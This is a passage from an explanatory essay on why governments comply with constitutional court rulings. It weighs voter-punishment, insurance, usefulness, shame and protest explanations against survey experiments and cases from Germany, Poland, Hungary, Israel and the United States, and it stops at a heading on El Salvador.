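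Observers disagree about how often German legislatures evade the court's rulings. The *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a leading newspaper, concluded in 1998 that legislative majorities routinely evade rulings that are politically damaging or expensive to carry out. Schroeder considers evasion uncommon overall, but frequent enough for the court to take the threat seriously.

Vanberg's statistics show how judges behave, which is only indirect evidence about voters. If judges are more cautious in cases that get little public attention, they presumably believe that publicity restrains governments, but they could be wrong. Obscure cases also differ from prominent ones in other ways that could explain the caution. A dispute over tax details, for example, may attract little attention and also give judges little reason to think they understand the matter better than parliament does. *Sind Bundesverfassungsrichter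 'rationale Trottel'?*, a German critique whose title asks whether the court's judges are "rational fools", argues that important parts of Vanberg's model are inconsistent and that another explanation fits the data better.

Krehbiel's work on the same court supports Vanberg. Using cases from 1983 to 2013, Krehbiel found evidence that the court holds public hearings to draw attention to a case when it fears the government won't comply. If so, the court partly controls p, although publicity does not always help a court.

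Schroeder's 2022 study looked for caution in another way. It covered 417 legal provisions passed between 1977 and 2015 and later challenged before the court, which struck down 213 of them (51 percent). Schroeder searched the final parliamentary debates and voting declarations for lawmakers who had called a provision unconstitutional. Members of the opposition had done so for 102 provisions, and members of the governing coalition for 34.

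When only the opposition had objected to a provision, the court was about 10 percentage points more likely to strike it down than when nobody had, as one would expect if the objections were sometimes right. But when members of the governing coalition had objected too, the court was about 21 points less likely to strike it down than when only the opposition had. This is surprising, since politicians seldom accuse their own side of breaking the constitution without good reason.

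Schroeder's explanation is that a government that overrides its own members' doubts has shown how much it wants the policy. In the simplified condition, the court has learned that B is high, so it expects trouble. Interviews with former lawmakers and members of the government suggest that some do think this way. They told Schroeder they pay attention to the court's past rulings and to expert advice, but one senior lawmaker also said that refusing to take any risk would leave too little room to make policy, and that "it is us who are in charge of politics".

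The result depends on those 34 provisions, and its statistical significance depends on which other factors the analysis accounts for. The objectors may also have been mistaken. In the early 1990s, more than 100 members of the governing coalition objected to limits on claims for property expropriated in eastern Germany, and the court found the limits constitutional. Even if Schroeder is right about the judges, the study did not measure public attention or the votes a government would lose, so it is better evidence that courts anticipate disobedience than that voters are usually what prevents it.

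### Why voters would take the court's side

Vanberg's model assumes that the public supports the court to some degree. Legitimacy theory attributes that support to loyalty, but voters may have other reasons to side with a court against a government they elected.

In *Court of Public Opinion* (2004), Matthew Stephenson offers an explanation that does not require loyalty. Voters often cannot tell whether a policy is good for them, but they can learn something from a court's rulings if the court is more likely to strike down bad policies than good ones.

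A simple example with invented numbers shows how this works. A voter thinks there is a 40 percent chance that a new measure is bad for her, so she is inclined to support it. She also believes that the court strikes down 80 percent of bad measures and 20 percent of good ones. When the court strikes this one down, the chance that it is bad becomes

(0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.73

She now has reason to want the measure gone and to vote against a government that keeps it. If she believed that the court struck down 60 percent of good measures, the ruling would raise the chance that this measure is bad to only 47 percent, and she would still side with the government. She would also side with the government if she had trusted it much more to begin with. If she had first put the chance that the measure is bad at 10 percent, a ruling from the better court would raise it to only 31 percent.

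How many votes a government loses by defying a court depends on what voters think of both the government and the court. A popular government can therefore get away with more defiance than an unpopular one, even against the same court.

This voter supports the court because she thinks it is probably right, while the loyal citizen in Gibson's surveys accepts its decision even when sure that it is wrong. Stephenson's explanation therefore works best on technical questions about which people have no firm opinion. But voters are also least likely to notice when officials disobey rulings on these questions.

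Barry Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law*, addresses a different problem, which is that citizens can restrain a ruler only if enough of them act together. In his example, a ruler wants to seize the property of one of two groups of citizens. The victims lose 6 if the seizure succeeds. Any group that resists loses 1, and resistance succeeds only if both groups take part. The victims therefore lose 7 if they resist alone, but each group loses only 1 if both resist. The victims should resist only if they expect the other group to join them, and the other group has no reason to join unless it fears being the next target or hopes for similar help later.

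Acting together is even harder when citizens disagree about what counts as an abuse. Weingast argues that they need a clear line, known to everyone, so that each group can expect the others to react when the ruler crosses it. He was writing mainly about constitutions and agreements between political elites, but a court ruling can serve the same purpose. Constitutions are often vague, but when a court rules against the government, it announces on a particular day that the government has broken a constitutional limit. People who hear the ruling also know that others have heard it, so they may protest or vote against the government partly because they expect others to do the same.

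If this is right, C depends on whether people expect others to react, as well as on how strongly each person feels about the court. It could therefore fall suddenly from a large value to almost nothing if those expectations change, even if private opinions of the court hardly do. The signal also has to reach the government's supporters as well as its opponents. If supporters regard a ruling as a move by the other party, the ruling will unite only people who already opposed the government.

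### Voters, elections and blame

This argument assumes that voters care more about the government obeying the court than about getting the policy they want, which experiments have tested. The Bavarian crucifix dispute is a difficult case for the theory, because almost everyone knew about it and the state premier still promised to resist. The premier needed the votes of Bavarians, many of whom opposed the ruling. A politician in that position may lose few votes by defying the court, or even win some.

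Bavaria still presented its revised ordinance as carrying out the judgment, although a Swiss newspaper that Vanberg cites concluded in December 1995 that almost nothing had changed in Bavarian schools. Some politicians who criticized the ruling also argued against openly defying it, and one of the judges published a newspaper article on why a judicial ruling deserves respect. Respect for the court may therefore have led politicians to claim that they were complying without leading them to take down the crosses.

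The theory also applies only where a government can lose elections. Where a ruler controls the result, C is close to zero however much people admire the court, unless they are prepared to protest or withhold their cooperation in other ways. In Russia, regional governments routinely ignored the Constitutional Court's rulings against their claims to sovereignty, and one refused even to publish them. In late 2001 President Vladimir Putin proposed a law that set strict deadlines for compliance, and parliament passed it. The law penalized regional governments but exempted federal institutions. The pressure to obey came from a central government that found the court useful, and it did not extend to the central government itself.

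Competitive elections can also help a court by removing the people who would disobey it. Constitutional rulings often come years after a law has passed. European governments last about 500 to 700 days on average, according to studies that Epstein and Knight cite, while constitutional judges there serve more than nine years. The government that has to carry out a ruling may therefore never have wanted the law.

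Schroeder's 2018 model, which builds on this, sets the court's loss from letting an unconstitutional policy stand at 1. If the government cares strongly about the policy, the court strikes it down only when the probability that this government will still be in office, plus the court's loss from striking the policy down, is less than 1. If the loss from striking it down is 0.3, the court does so when the government has less than a 70 percent chance of still being in office. A court with little public support may therefore still strike down laws when elections are close, though Schroeder adds that such a court generally fails to deter governments from passing unconstitutional laws.

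The same delay makes it harder for voters to know whom to blame. One government passes the law, another receives the ruling, and a third may miss the deadline. Responsibility can also be shared by many officials at once. After the 1983 ruling against the legislative veto, the US Congress removed such vetoes from some statutes while adding them to others. Hundreds of legislators took part, and agencies went along with what the political scientist Louis Fisher calls "pragmatic agreements" between the elected branches. A voter who disapproved would have had trouble deciding whom to vote against.

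Misplaced blame weakens the pressure on officials just as ignorance does. If B is 4, C is 10 and p is 0.6, officials expect to lose 6 by disobeying, which is more than B, so they obey. If half of the voters who notice blame somebody else, the expected loss falls to 3, which is less than B, so officials disobey.

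## The case that courts are obeyed for other reasons

Governments obey many rulings that hardly anyone outside the case has heard of, even though voters often miss disobedience or blame the wrong people for it. Fear of voters cannot easily explain this obedience. Some scholars therefore explain it by the benefits politicians get from courts and the shame officials would feel at disobeying. Others think organized protest protects courts better than favorable public opinion does.

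### Insurance against losing power

A party that may lose the next election has reason to want judges who can restrain the winner. Ginsburg (2002), in *Economic Analysis and the Design of Constitutional Courts*, calls this the insurance model. Politicians writing a constitution don't know who will win the election that follows. A strong court will protect them if they lose, although it will also get in their way if they govern. Ginsburg calls this "cheap minoritarianism" because a court with a few judges costs less to run than, for example, a second house of parliament.

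Ginsburg states the choice as an inequality. In symbols, politicians will create a court with the power of constitutional review if

q × L > A

Here q is a party's chance of losing the election, L is how much defeat would harm it without a court's protection, and A is the harm from giving power to judges who may not do what it wants. If L is 10 and A is 3, a party will want the court once its chance of losing is above 30 percent, and a party certain to win will not want one.

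An older theory, from William Landes and Richard Posner, held that politicians want independent courts because such courts make political bargains last. Ginsburg points out that, on this theory, small parties should demand a stronger court when they face a dominant party that might break its word. If courts are instead insurance against losing power, a dominant party should insist on a weaker court because it expects to govern. Ginsburg used data from Eastern Europe to compare the design of constitutional courts in eighteen countries with the strength of the largest party in each legislature. Courts tended to be more independent and powerful where politics was more divided, as the insurance model predicts.

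The test covers only eighteen countries, and it examines why politicians create courts, not why they later obey them. Insurance can explain obedience only if the party in power believes that a court it leaves intact now will still exist when it needs one. In that case, a government that fears losing the next election should obey even a court with little public support, but it may stop obeying even a popular court once it feels secure.

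Hungary fits this pattern. *Judicial Independence and Court-Curbing* (Versteeg 2026) describes how the country's constitutional court struck down roughly a third of the legislation it reviewed between 1990 and 1995. In 2010 the Fidesz party won more than two-thirds of the seats in parliament. It then changed the rules to let it nominate judges alone, enlarged the court, and removed many fiscal matters from the court's jurisdiction.

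Poland fits the insurance explanation less well. The Law and Justice party had already governed once and lost power when it won the 2015 election with 37 percent of the vote, so it had good reason to want insurance. Instead it moved against the Constitutional Tribunal within weeks. The outgoing government had given it an excuse by filling five seats on the tribunal, two of which would not fall vacant until after the new parliament took over. Law and Justice appointed its own judges to all five. The tribunal ruled that the party was entitled to fill only two, and the tribunal's chairman refused to let the other three judges start work. That left twelve judges sitting, and parliament passed a law requiring thirteen to hear a case. The tribunal struck down the law, and the government refused to publish the ruling. The standoff ended after about a year, when the chairman's term expired and his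 successor admitted the three judges.

Law and Justice may have thought the tribunal offered it no insurance, because a court insures only parties that expect it to treat them fairly after they lose power. The previous government had appointed every judge on the tribunal, and Versteeg reports that the party saw it as serving the opposition.

The insurance model also has to explain what stops a government that expects to stay in power from wrecking the court it inherits. Ginsburg answers that constitutions are hard to amend and that manipulating a court is "politically costly". Defenders of the public-support account can reply that this is largely because voters would punish it. On that view, politicians want a court as insurance but cannot easily get rid of it because the public supports it.

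### Courts that politicians find useful

A court can also be useful to politicians while they are in office. Whittington, in *Legislative sanctions and the strategic environment of judicial review*, begins from the fact that legislators can seldom punish a court for a single decision. If they impeach judges, add seats or cut the court's jurisdiction, they affect everything else it does. They therefore have to weigh all the decisions they expect from it, and should attack the court only if

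harm from decisions they dislike > value of decisions they like + political cost of attacking

Whittington argues that legislators have reason to value even a court that agrees with them, because judges see how a law works in practice and can correct failures that the legislature did not foresee. In the early United States, Congress sometimes appeared to have granted the same piece of western land to two different people, and the Supreme Court resolved these mistakes by protecting the earlier grant. Friendly judges can also keep policies stable, guard against electoral uncertainty and discipline other politicians. In *Political Supports for an Independent Judiciary*, a blog post on The Volokh Conspiracy, Whittington adds that presidents have let unelected judges take the blame for unpopular outcomes.

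If courts had no such uses, Whittington argues, only the public's regard for judicial independence would protect them, and he considers this "a fairly slim support". But his own inequality allows public support to matter even when courts are useful. If legislators lose 6 from the decisions they dislike, gain 5 from those they like, and would lose 2 by attacking the court, they leave it alone because 6 is less than 5 plus 2. They would attack it if the useful decisions disappeared, but also if the public stopped caring and they no longer lost anything by attacking.

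The two accounts differ over courts that please the government but matter little to the public. Whittington would expect such a court to be safe. Egypt is a good example, because its presidents did not have to fear losing elections. According to the political scientist Tamir Moustafa, whose work Versteeg summarizes, President Anwar Sadat created an independent constitutional court to attract foreign investors, and the government long obeyed its rulings to keep those investors.

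Other cases fit both accounts. In 2000 the US Supreme Court's ruling in *Bush v. Gore* settled a presidential election in favor of George W. Bush, and supporters of Al Gore accepted it. The political theorist Russell Hardin thought they did so because they feared the disorder that might follow if nobody had the last word. Gibson, Caldeira and Spence attributed the acceptance to the Court's legitimacy. Acceptance alone cannot show which explanation is right, and some of Gore's supporters may have had both reasons.

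Whittington deliberately limits his argument to attacks on courts, leaving out evasion of their rulings. Politicians may want to keep a court because it is useful and still evade the rulings they dislike. Versteeg expects them to do this by complying narrowly or criticizing a decision while leaving the court itself alone. Usefulness may therefore better explain why courts survive than why officials carry out a particular ruling.

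### Help from other institutions

*Political Support and Structural Constitutional Law* (Landau, 2016) deals more directly with individual rulings. It focuses on structural rulings, which decide who holds which powers, such as whether a president may govern by emergency decree. These rulings threaten powerful people, who can often find another route to the same end. In 1995, for example, the US Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on guns near schools because it went beyond Congress's power to regulate commerce between states. Congress then passed nearly the same ban, adding a requirement that the gun be linked to interstate commerce.

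Landau argues that a court cannot, by itself, block every way officials might overstep their powers. He thinks it needs other institutions and civil society groups to help, or at least not to collude with those officials. He tests this on four projects of Colombia's Constitutional Court. The court succeeded in limiting presidents' use of emergency powers and in stopping them from staying in office indefinitely. Its results were much less clear when it tried to reduce presidents' power to make policy alone and to strengthen the historically weak Congress, which judges can't force to legislate. Landau thinks the main difference was how much support the court had from other institutions and civil society.

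This would explain why the same court wins on one question and fails on another. Differences in public attention, which Krehbiel emphasizes, may also explain some of the Colombian results. Anyone can see whether a president has left office, but it is much harder to tell whether Congress has become stronger. For that reason alone, Vanberg's model would predict more success with enforcing term limits than with strengthening Congress.

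Landau also counts the public among a court's possible supporters, and notes that support from either politicians or the public can make disobedience more visible and therefore more damaging to those who disobey. An opposition party that wants the court to win has a strong reason to tell voters when the government disobeys a ruling. In the earlier inequality, political allies can therefore raise *p*, the chance that the public notices.

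### Contempt without punishment

Agency managers and government lawyers, who do not face elections, do much of the work of complying with court orders. If they disobey, a judge can hold them in contempt and, in principle, fine or jail them. *The Endgame of Administrative Law* (Parrillo 2018) examines how often judges hold US federal agencies in contempt. Parrillo's team went through more than 12,000 search results in a database of court opinions and found 67 cases with a contempt finding. In court dockets from about 1990 onward, they found 15 more contempt findings and over 1,400 suits in which someone had started contempt proceedings against an agency.

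Contempt findings seldom led to serious punishment. Judges tried to fine agencies in thirteen cases, but higher courts or other supervising bodies blocked ten of the fines, sometimes with only hours to spare. The other three were tiny, and nobody appealed them. In 43 cases the judge imposed no penalty, or only a narrow award of legal fees. The largest such award Parrillo found was about $625,000, in a case about mismanagement of Native American trust accounts by the Interior Department, which had a budget of $7.8 billion. Higher courts usually blocked a penalty for a reason specific to the case and avoided ruling that judges could never impose one, so officials could not be quite sure they were safe.

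Agencies still tried to avoid contempt. According to a 1985 report, managers at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) took the threat "quite seriously and personally, even though the threat is not real". The political scientist Robert Hume interviewed about 35 current and former officials from various agencies, and one told him that "if we think there might be a contempt citation, we will back off".

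Parrillo argues that agency officials obey courts to avoid shame. They work among lawyers, lobbyists, congressional staff and journalists who expect them to obey court orders, and a contempt finding publicly marks them as having disobeyed. When a judge held Interior Secretary Gale Norton in contempt in the trust accounts case in 2002, she faced neither a fine nor jail, but the finding put her on the front page of the *Washington Post*. She hired a private lawyer to appeal on her own behalf, alongside the government's lawyers, and a higher court overturned the finding.

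Government lawyers have another reason to care about contempt findings. Most agencies can appear in court only through the Justice Department, whose career lawyers face the same judges year after year and need those judges to trust what they say. The agencies cannot fire these lawyers, so the lawyers may still want to avoid a contempt finding when the agency does not mind one.

If Parrillo is right, officials should obey even when voters are not watching, because the people whose opinion they value will notice if they don't. But they may obey in a way that achieves very little. In 1984 the EPA missed a court deadline for limits on radioactive air pollution after its scientific advisers had said that the proposed limits had no scientific basis. The judge held the agency's head, William Ruckelshaus, in contempt but imposed no penalty. The EPA then issued limits above the industry's existing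 emissions. This satisfied the order, which required the agency to issue a rule but did not specify how strict it should be.

Defenders of the public-support account can point out that shame needs an audience, and that newspapers helped provide one for Norton and Ruckelshaus. Parrillo thinks the audience may include some voters. He also leaves open where the norm of obedience came from. The possible sources he mentions include faith in the courts' fairness, their prestige, and their usefulness to politicians. Public loyalty may therefore have helped create a norm that now works without much public attention.

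Parrillo expected the norm to have limits. Officials obey partly because they see others obeying, and contempt findings could become less shameful if each party dismissed those against its own side, though in 2002 Republicans who defended Norton were still fairly respectful of the judge. He also argued that a president would risk stopping the marshals from enforcing a court's penalties only over something of extreme personal importance.

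Recent deportation cases test those limits. In September 2026 a judge appointed by President Trump again held his administration in contempt over a deportation (Lotz, 2026, *Trump-appointed judge again holds admin in contempt over deportation*). The government had twice deported the same asylum-seeker to El Salvador, violating three court orders, according to ABC News' *Judge finds Trump administration in contempt for twice deporting asylum-seeker* (2026). Shame evidently did not prevent this. In another case, officials had sent more than 100 Venezuelan men to a Salvadoran prison despite a judge's order, and personal punishment remained possible. News From The States' *Appeals court poised to allow contempt probe of DHS deportation flights* (2026) reported that most of the appeals judges seemed inclined to let a criminal contempt investigation continue.

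Government lawyers may also protect courts less than Parrillo's evidence suggests. *Public Opinion Won't Protect the Courts* (O'Donohue 2025) describes a complaint in which a Justice Department lawyer alleged that a senior official, Emil Bove, had told subordinates he was willing to ignore court orders. The department fired the lawyer, and the president nominated Bove to a federal appeals court. The Justice Department can fire its own lawyers for insisting on obedience, even though other agencies can't.

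### Protest rather than opinion

O'Donohue, a political scientist who studies attacks on courts, does not think public opinion will stop a president determined to disobey them. He argues that most voters care more about policy issues such as immigration or crime than about democratic principles. They also tend to feel more strongly about a party or leader than about judges. In 2021, for instance, most Salvadorans supported President Nayib Bukele when he removed the constitutional court's judges.

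He describes how leaders take advantage of this through "court-baiting". A leader adopts a popular policy that is very likely illegal, waits for the court to rule against it, and then accuses the judges of obstructing the will of the people. In Mexico, President Andrés Manuel López Obrador used the Supreme Court's decisions against policies such as military control of the National Guard to win support for curbing the judiciary. In Turkey, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan did the same with a ruling against a measure that expanded the rights of Muslim women. O'Donohue believes the Trump administration is following this strategy on immigration, and Democracy Docket's *Trump's New Plan to Undermine Judges* applies the idea to the administration's deportation of migrants to countries other than their own.

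A leader who baits a court wants everyone to notice the conflict, whereas the government in Vanberg's model hopes that nobody will. However, it is hard to prove that a leader chose a policy in order to provoke a court. Politicians often adopt policies of doubtful legality simply because they are popular, and attack the judges only after losing in court.

According to O'Donohue, coordinated action by citizens, businesses, civil society organizations and public officials does protect courts. His main example is Israel. In January 2023, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's government announced a plan to limit judicial review, let a bare majority of parliament override rulings, and change how the country selects judges. Protests continued for more than 29 weeks. Strikes disrupted airlines and medical services, law firms and business leaders condemned the plan, and military reservists threatened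 not to serve. Netanyahu paused the plan in March 2023.

O'Donohue argues that the protests encouraged other people to resist, including the defense minister, who publicly called for the plan's suspension, and that they gave the Supreme Court more legitimacy to act. He does not claim that they changed Netanyahu's mind. In July parliament passed the first part of the plan anyway, barring judges from reviewing whether ministers' decisions were reasonable. The Court struck this down by eight votes to seven in January 2024, the first time it had ever invalidated an amendment to one of the Basic Laws that serve as Israel's constitution. Versteeg notes that the government criticized the ruling but did not try to ignore or overturn it.

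The dispute continued after the protests. In 2025 parliament gave politicians more control over the choice of judges by replacing the bar association's two representatives on the selection committee with lawyers chosen by the governing coalition and the opposition. O'Donohue warns in *How Courts Undermine Democracy* that concentrating the power to select judges lets one group capture a court. A protest movement that helps a court win one case may therefore have to mobilize again to protect the court's membership.

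Brazil is his other success. President Jair Bolsonaro threatened to impeach judges, defy a judge's rulings and even close the highest court, until a coalition of parties defeated him. *How to Bring Authoritarians to Justice* adds that he had spent years casting doubt on the voting system before he lost the 2022 election. This is weaker evidence against the public-support account, because Bolsonaro lost power through votes. The parties' cooperation may have been essential, but many Brazilians may have voted against him for reasons unrelated to courts.

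If O'Donohue is right, opinion polls are a poor guide to whether a court is safe. A minority that can ground aircraft or withhold military service may protect a court better than a majority that only expresses approval in polls. To test this, researchers would need to count the protests that failed as well as those that succeeded.

Whittington, who otherwise emphasizes politicians' calculations, sees the Israeli protests as an example of diffuse support. He argues that the possibility of such protests deters politicians from attacking courts, and that explanations based on elites and on the public are compatible. *Protecting the Guardians* (Da Cruz and Trubek 2026) makes a similar point about the officials who carry out rulings, since they ultimately answer to the public. A defense minister who breaks with his government, or a party that joins a coalition, presumably thinks about how voters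 will react.

Part of this disagreement is about measurement. O'Donohue values mobilization because it takes effort and so shows firmer commitment than a survey answer. Gibson's index measures how many people say they would keep the court, but not how many would go on strike for it. Organizations can also solve Weingast's problem of getting people to act together, which private loyalty alone does not solve.

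But the reply that elites always have the public in mind can explain any act of obedience. If an agency lawyer obeys an order nobody has heard of, one can say the lawyer was anticipating voters who might have found out. The public-support account is testable only if it specifies which officials would lose support by disobeying, and roughly how much.

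## Do citizens punish officials who defy a court?

Researchers can estimate how much support an official would lose by disobeying a court, even if no official has done so. They describe a situation to a large sample of people, randomly vary one detail, such as how a court has ruled, and compare the groups' reactions. Michael Nelson says that political scientists often assume governments face consequences for ignoring courts, but have seldom tested this.

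### Ignoring a court in four countries

The most direct test is in *The Efficacy of Judicial Review* (2025), a book by Nelson, Amanda Driscoll and Jay Krehbiel. In 2021 they surveyed nationally representative samples in the United States, Germany, Poland and Hungary. They told Grossmann in *Can judicial review stop a lawless executive?* (2025) that the COVID-19 pandemic made it possible to compare these countries. Courts in different countries usually hear very different cases, but governments everywhere were then imposing lockdowns that people challenged in court.

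*Public Support for the Rule of Law*, by Nelson and Krehbiel, summarizes an experiment in which respondents read about a national lockdown of doubtful constitutionality. Some read that their country's highest court had upheld it and others that the court had struck it down, but in both versions the government went ahead. Americans and Germans were less supportive when the government was defying the court than when the court had approved the lockdown, and the size of the gap depended on how strongly they valued the rule of law. In Poland and Hungary, the court's decision made no difference, even to the people who valued the rule of law most.

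The researchers explain this by comparing a court to a fire alarm, which people act on only if they trust it. The Polish and Hungarian governments had brought their constitutional courts under political control, so people could dismiss a ruling as politics. The results suggest that few Poles or Hungarians reasoned that a measure must be especially bad if judges who usually side with the government ruled against it.

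The experiment compares defying a court with having its approval, so the difference may combine a penalty for defiance with a boost from approval. Suppose 60 percent of people would support a lockdown the court had upheld, 55 percent would support one it had not ruled on, and 50 percent would support one it had struck down. The gap between the first and the last is 10 points, but only 5 of them are a penalty for defiance. Poland and Hungary also differ from Germany and the United States in many ways besides the independence of their courts, and any of these might explain why their citizens reacted differently.

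Nelson told Grossmann that the effect "isn't enormous" and appears only among some people. Changing the political party of the executive, or of the person bringing the case, did not alter the main finding. But the team ran another American survey in early 2025, when President Trump was clashing with the courts, and found that ignoring a court did not reduce his support among Democrats, who already opposed what he was doing. He could lose support only among Republicans, and Nelson said not many of them were upset when he challenged the rule of law.

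In 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the president could not impose tariffs under emergency powers. In a July survey of 1,076 adults by Marquette Law School (2026), 66 percent favored the decision, but only 39 percent of Republicans did. Most of the voters the president could have lost by defying the Court therefore did not favor its ruling.

Driscoll told Grossmann that early results from the team's newer research suggest people also respond to lower courts. She had expected them to respond less to these courts, which are less well known than a supreme court. Krehbiel added that the effect does not seem to be confined to the pandemic.

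### What politicians pay for attacking a court

Most other experiments are about court curbing, meaning measures by elected officials that cut a court's powers, independence or membership. A politician who proposes such a measure is not disobeying the court, and voters may be more forgiving of this than of defiance. But if loyalty protects courts in the way Vanberg and Gibson suggest, voters should punish both.

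*The Costs of Court Curbing* (2023) describes two experiments. In August 2021, Driscoll and Nelson told a representative sample of 2,000 Americans about a US senator seeking re-election. In one version he supported a plan to stop the Supreme Court from deciding cases on issues such as abortion and school prayer. In another he opposed the plan, and in a third he only issued a statement honoring the Court. Some people read that he belonged to their party, some that he belonged to the other party, and some read nothing about his party. Driscoll and Nelson combined each person's views of the plan and the senator, including whether they would campaign or vote for him, into a support score from 0 to 1.

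When the description left out the senator's party, supporting the plan lowered his score by .14 compared with opposing it, and by .19 compared with honoring the Court. People also penalized senators of their own party, and the penalty was not measurably different from the one they gave the other party's senators. A senator's party still affected his score more than his stance toward the Court did. A senator who supported the plan scored .42 among members of his own party and .19 among members of the other.

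The penalty came mainly from people with high diffuse support. Among the most loyal third of the sample, the senator's penalty for supporting the plan rather than opposing it was about .20. Among the remaining two-thirds, Driscoll and Nelson found no evidence of a penalty.

They also asked each person to divide $1,000 in campaign donations among the senator, his opponent and a candidate in a different Senate race. If people did not know the senator's party, he received $132 less when he supported the plan than when he opposed it, and almost all of that money went to his opponent. If he belonged to their own party, he lost $104, but only $29 of it went to his opponent. Even the most loyal third, who took $264 away from a senator of their own party, sent $237 of it to the other race rather than help defeat him. If he belonged to the other party, whether he supported the plan made no measurable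 difference, because people gave him so little anyway. Nelson described the same limit for Trump and the Democrats.

The second experiment, from November 2019, was closer to a real election because voters had other things to consider. A thousand people recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, chose one imaginary candidate from each of fifteen pairs. The candidates differed on college tuition, tariffs on Chinese goods, background checks for gun buyers, discrimination against LGBT people, and the Supreme Court. When a Democrat faced a Republican, supporting court curbing reduced a candidate's chance of being chosen by about 4 percentage points. Supporting background checks or protection from discrimination raised it by 13 to 15 points, and belonging to the respondent's party raised it by about 25. When both candidates belonged to the respondent's party,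 as in a primary, the penalty for court curbing was about 6 points.

Again, only the most loyal third of voters reacted clearly. They were about 15 percentage points less likely to choose a candidate who supported court curbing. Averaged over all voters, that is about 5 points, which accounts for the entire average penalty.

Losing 4 points would decide a close race. But Driscoll and Nelson note that half of the candidates who win open congressional seats get more than 60 percent of the vote, so many politicians could lose that much and still win.

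Voters might dislike attacks on any institution, in which case the penalty would not be specific to courts. Driscoll and Nelson (2023) tested this in *Are courts "different?"* with a 2019 survey of 1,586 Americans. Respondents rated a senator who proposed to limit the Supreme Court's power over cases about LGBT students, to limit the Department of Education's power to regulate the same subject, or to name a post office after Benjamin Franklin. The senator's average support score was .52 for the post office proposal, .07 lower for attacking the department, and a further .06 lower for attacking the Court.

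Attacking the Court hurt the senator more than attacking the department did, but mainly among people who were already unlikely to vote for him. The extra penalty was .10 among respondents from the other party and .03, too small to distinguish from chance, among respondents from his own. How people said they would vote did not differ between the two attacks. The survey had only about 176 people for each combination of proposal and party, so it could have missed a modest effect.

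The evidence from Europe is somewhat more encouraging for courts. In *Citizens' Commitment to Judicial Independence*, Engst and Gschwend ran choice experiments on judicial reforms in nine European countries and found some commitment to independent courts in all of them. They study the dilemma people face when their own government proposes to weaken the judges. But it is easier to reject such a reform in a survey than to vote against the party that proposed it.

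### When defiance wins support

Some voters may like a politician better for ignoring a court. In *Executives Strike Back*, Montgomery, Rogol and Fleming (2024) told respondents that an executive from their own party was offended by recent Supreme Court decisions and was threatening to ignore future ones. This increased their support for executives who refuse to comply with the Court or criticize it in public. Respondents were also more likely to vote for a candidate who had ignored a decision that harmed their party.

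This is a serious problem for the theory that voters protect courts. If defying a court gains officials support, then *C*, the loss of support in the simplified version of Vanberg's model, is negative. Officials would have a reason to disobey even if they did not care about the policy, and they would want everyone to notice, like the court-baiting leaders O'Donohue describes.

A smaller test by Marquette Law School (2025) also suggests that people take cues from their leaders. In May 2025 it asked 1,004 adults whether Congress should impeach judges for ruling against some of Trump's actions. Among Republicans, 44 percent were in favor when the question mentioned that members of Congress had called for this, and 54 percent were when it mentioned Trump instead. Support among independents and Democrats was slightly lower when the question mentioned Trump, so the overall figure stayed at 30 percent.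 A president who attacks judges may therefore persuade his own supporters, whose backing he most needs to keep, without changing the national average.

Some court-curbing proposals are popular. In September 2026, 53 percent of Americans wanted to add justices to the Supreme Court and 79 percent wanted to limit their terms (Conway 2026, *Marquette Law School Poll finds approval of United States Supreme Court declines*). Supporters of term limits may see them as a way to improve the Court rather than punish it. Either way, a politician who proposes them has little reason to fear voters, so the label "court curbing" is a poor guide to what the public will resist.

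### Principles and policies in the polls

Most Americans say presidents should obey courts, but fewer do when asked about a policy they care about. In a March 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,030 adults, 82 percent said the president should obey federal court rulings even if he doesn't want to. The pollsters also asked about Trump's use of a wartime law to deport people, which a judge had ordered him to stop. According to O'Donohue, 40 percent of adults thought the deportations should continue anyway, including 76 percent of Republicans but only 8 percent of Democrats.

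These percentages add up to 122, so at least 22 percent of adults must have agreed with both statements. Some of them may think that presidents should generally obey courts but that this case was an exception, or that the judge had no authority over the matter. Others may not have noticed the conflict.

The wording probably helped too. As quoted in The Sun Malaysia's *Majority of Americans believe presidents should obey the courts, Reuters/Ipsos poll finds*, the statement was that the administration should keep deporting "people they view as a risk". This includes the government's reason for defying the order but no reason for obeying it. When another poll that month asked about the power of judges instead, most people said judges should be able to stop Trump's deportations, according to WSB Radio's *Most Americans think judges should be able to stop Trump from deporting* (2025).

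Republicans look much more law-abiding in Marquette's May 2025 survey. In April the Supreme Court ruled that the administration must facilitate the return of Kilmar Abrego Garcia, whom the administration had wrongly deported to El Salvador. Fifty-nine percent of Republicans opposed the ruling, but 75 percent of them said that a president must obey the Supreme Court. So only about 15 percent of all Republicans both opposed the ruling and thought a president could ignore the Court.

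The difference between the two cases cannot easily explain the gap between 15 and 76 percent. Reuters/Ipsos asked whether the government should continue a particular policy, whereas Marquette asked whether presidents have the power to ignore the Supreme Court. A Republican could say that presidents must obey and still want these deportations to continue. Marquette's question is closer to measuring what people believe about the constitution, while the Reuters/Ipsos question may better indicate what they would tolerate. The court also matters a little. In the Marquette survey, 78 percent of Republicans said a president must obey the Supreme Court, and 72 percent said the same of "a federal court".

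Even support for the general principle depends partly on who is president. In December 2024, 79 percent of Democrats and 79 percent of Republicans said a president must obey the Supreme Court. By May 2025, after Trump had returned to office, the figure had risen to 93 percent among Democrats and hardly changed among Republicans. Marquette Law School reported that the overall figure was still 84 percent in September 2025.

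More recent polls suggest that repeated clashes between Trump and the courts have not eroded this belief. States United Democracy Center's *Americans Continue to Agree* reports a May 2026 YouGov survey of 1,537 adults in which about seven in ten agreed that Trump should respect court rulings that his administration's actions are illegal or unconstitutional. Among Republicans, 55 percent agreed, 15 percent disagreed (down 8 points from June 2025), and about 30 percent took neither side. Marquette's question offers only two answers, so some indifferent respondents in its polls may appear to support the courts.

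Another survey from May 2026 asked what a president should do about a law he believes is unconstitutional. Penn State's *Poll finds bipartisan support for US presidents enforcing Constitutional laws* (2026) reports that 78 percent of 1,000 adults said he should go to court and keep enforcing the law until the judges decide. Large majorities of both parties agreed. People agree most easily on general questions like this one, which named no president or policy.

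Many Americans doubt that the president shares their view. In Marquette's July 2026 survey, 54 percent thought the Supreme Court was going out of its way to avoid rulings that Trump might refuse to obey. Thirty-two percent of Republicans thought so, compared with 76 percent of Democrats.

### El Salvador's change of mind

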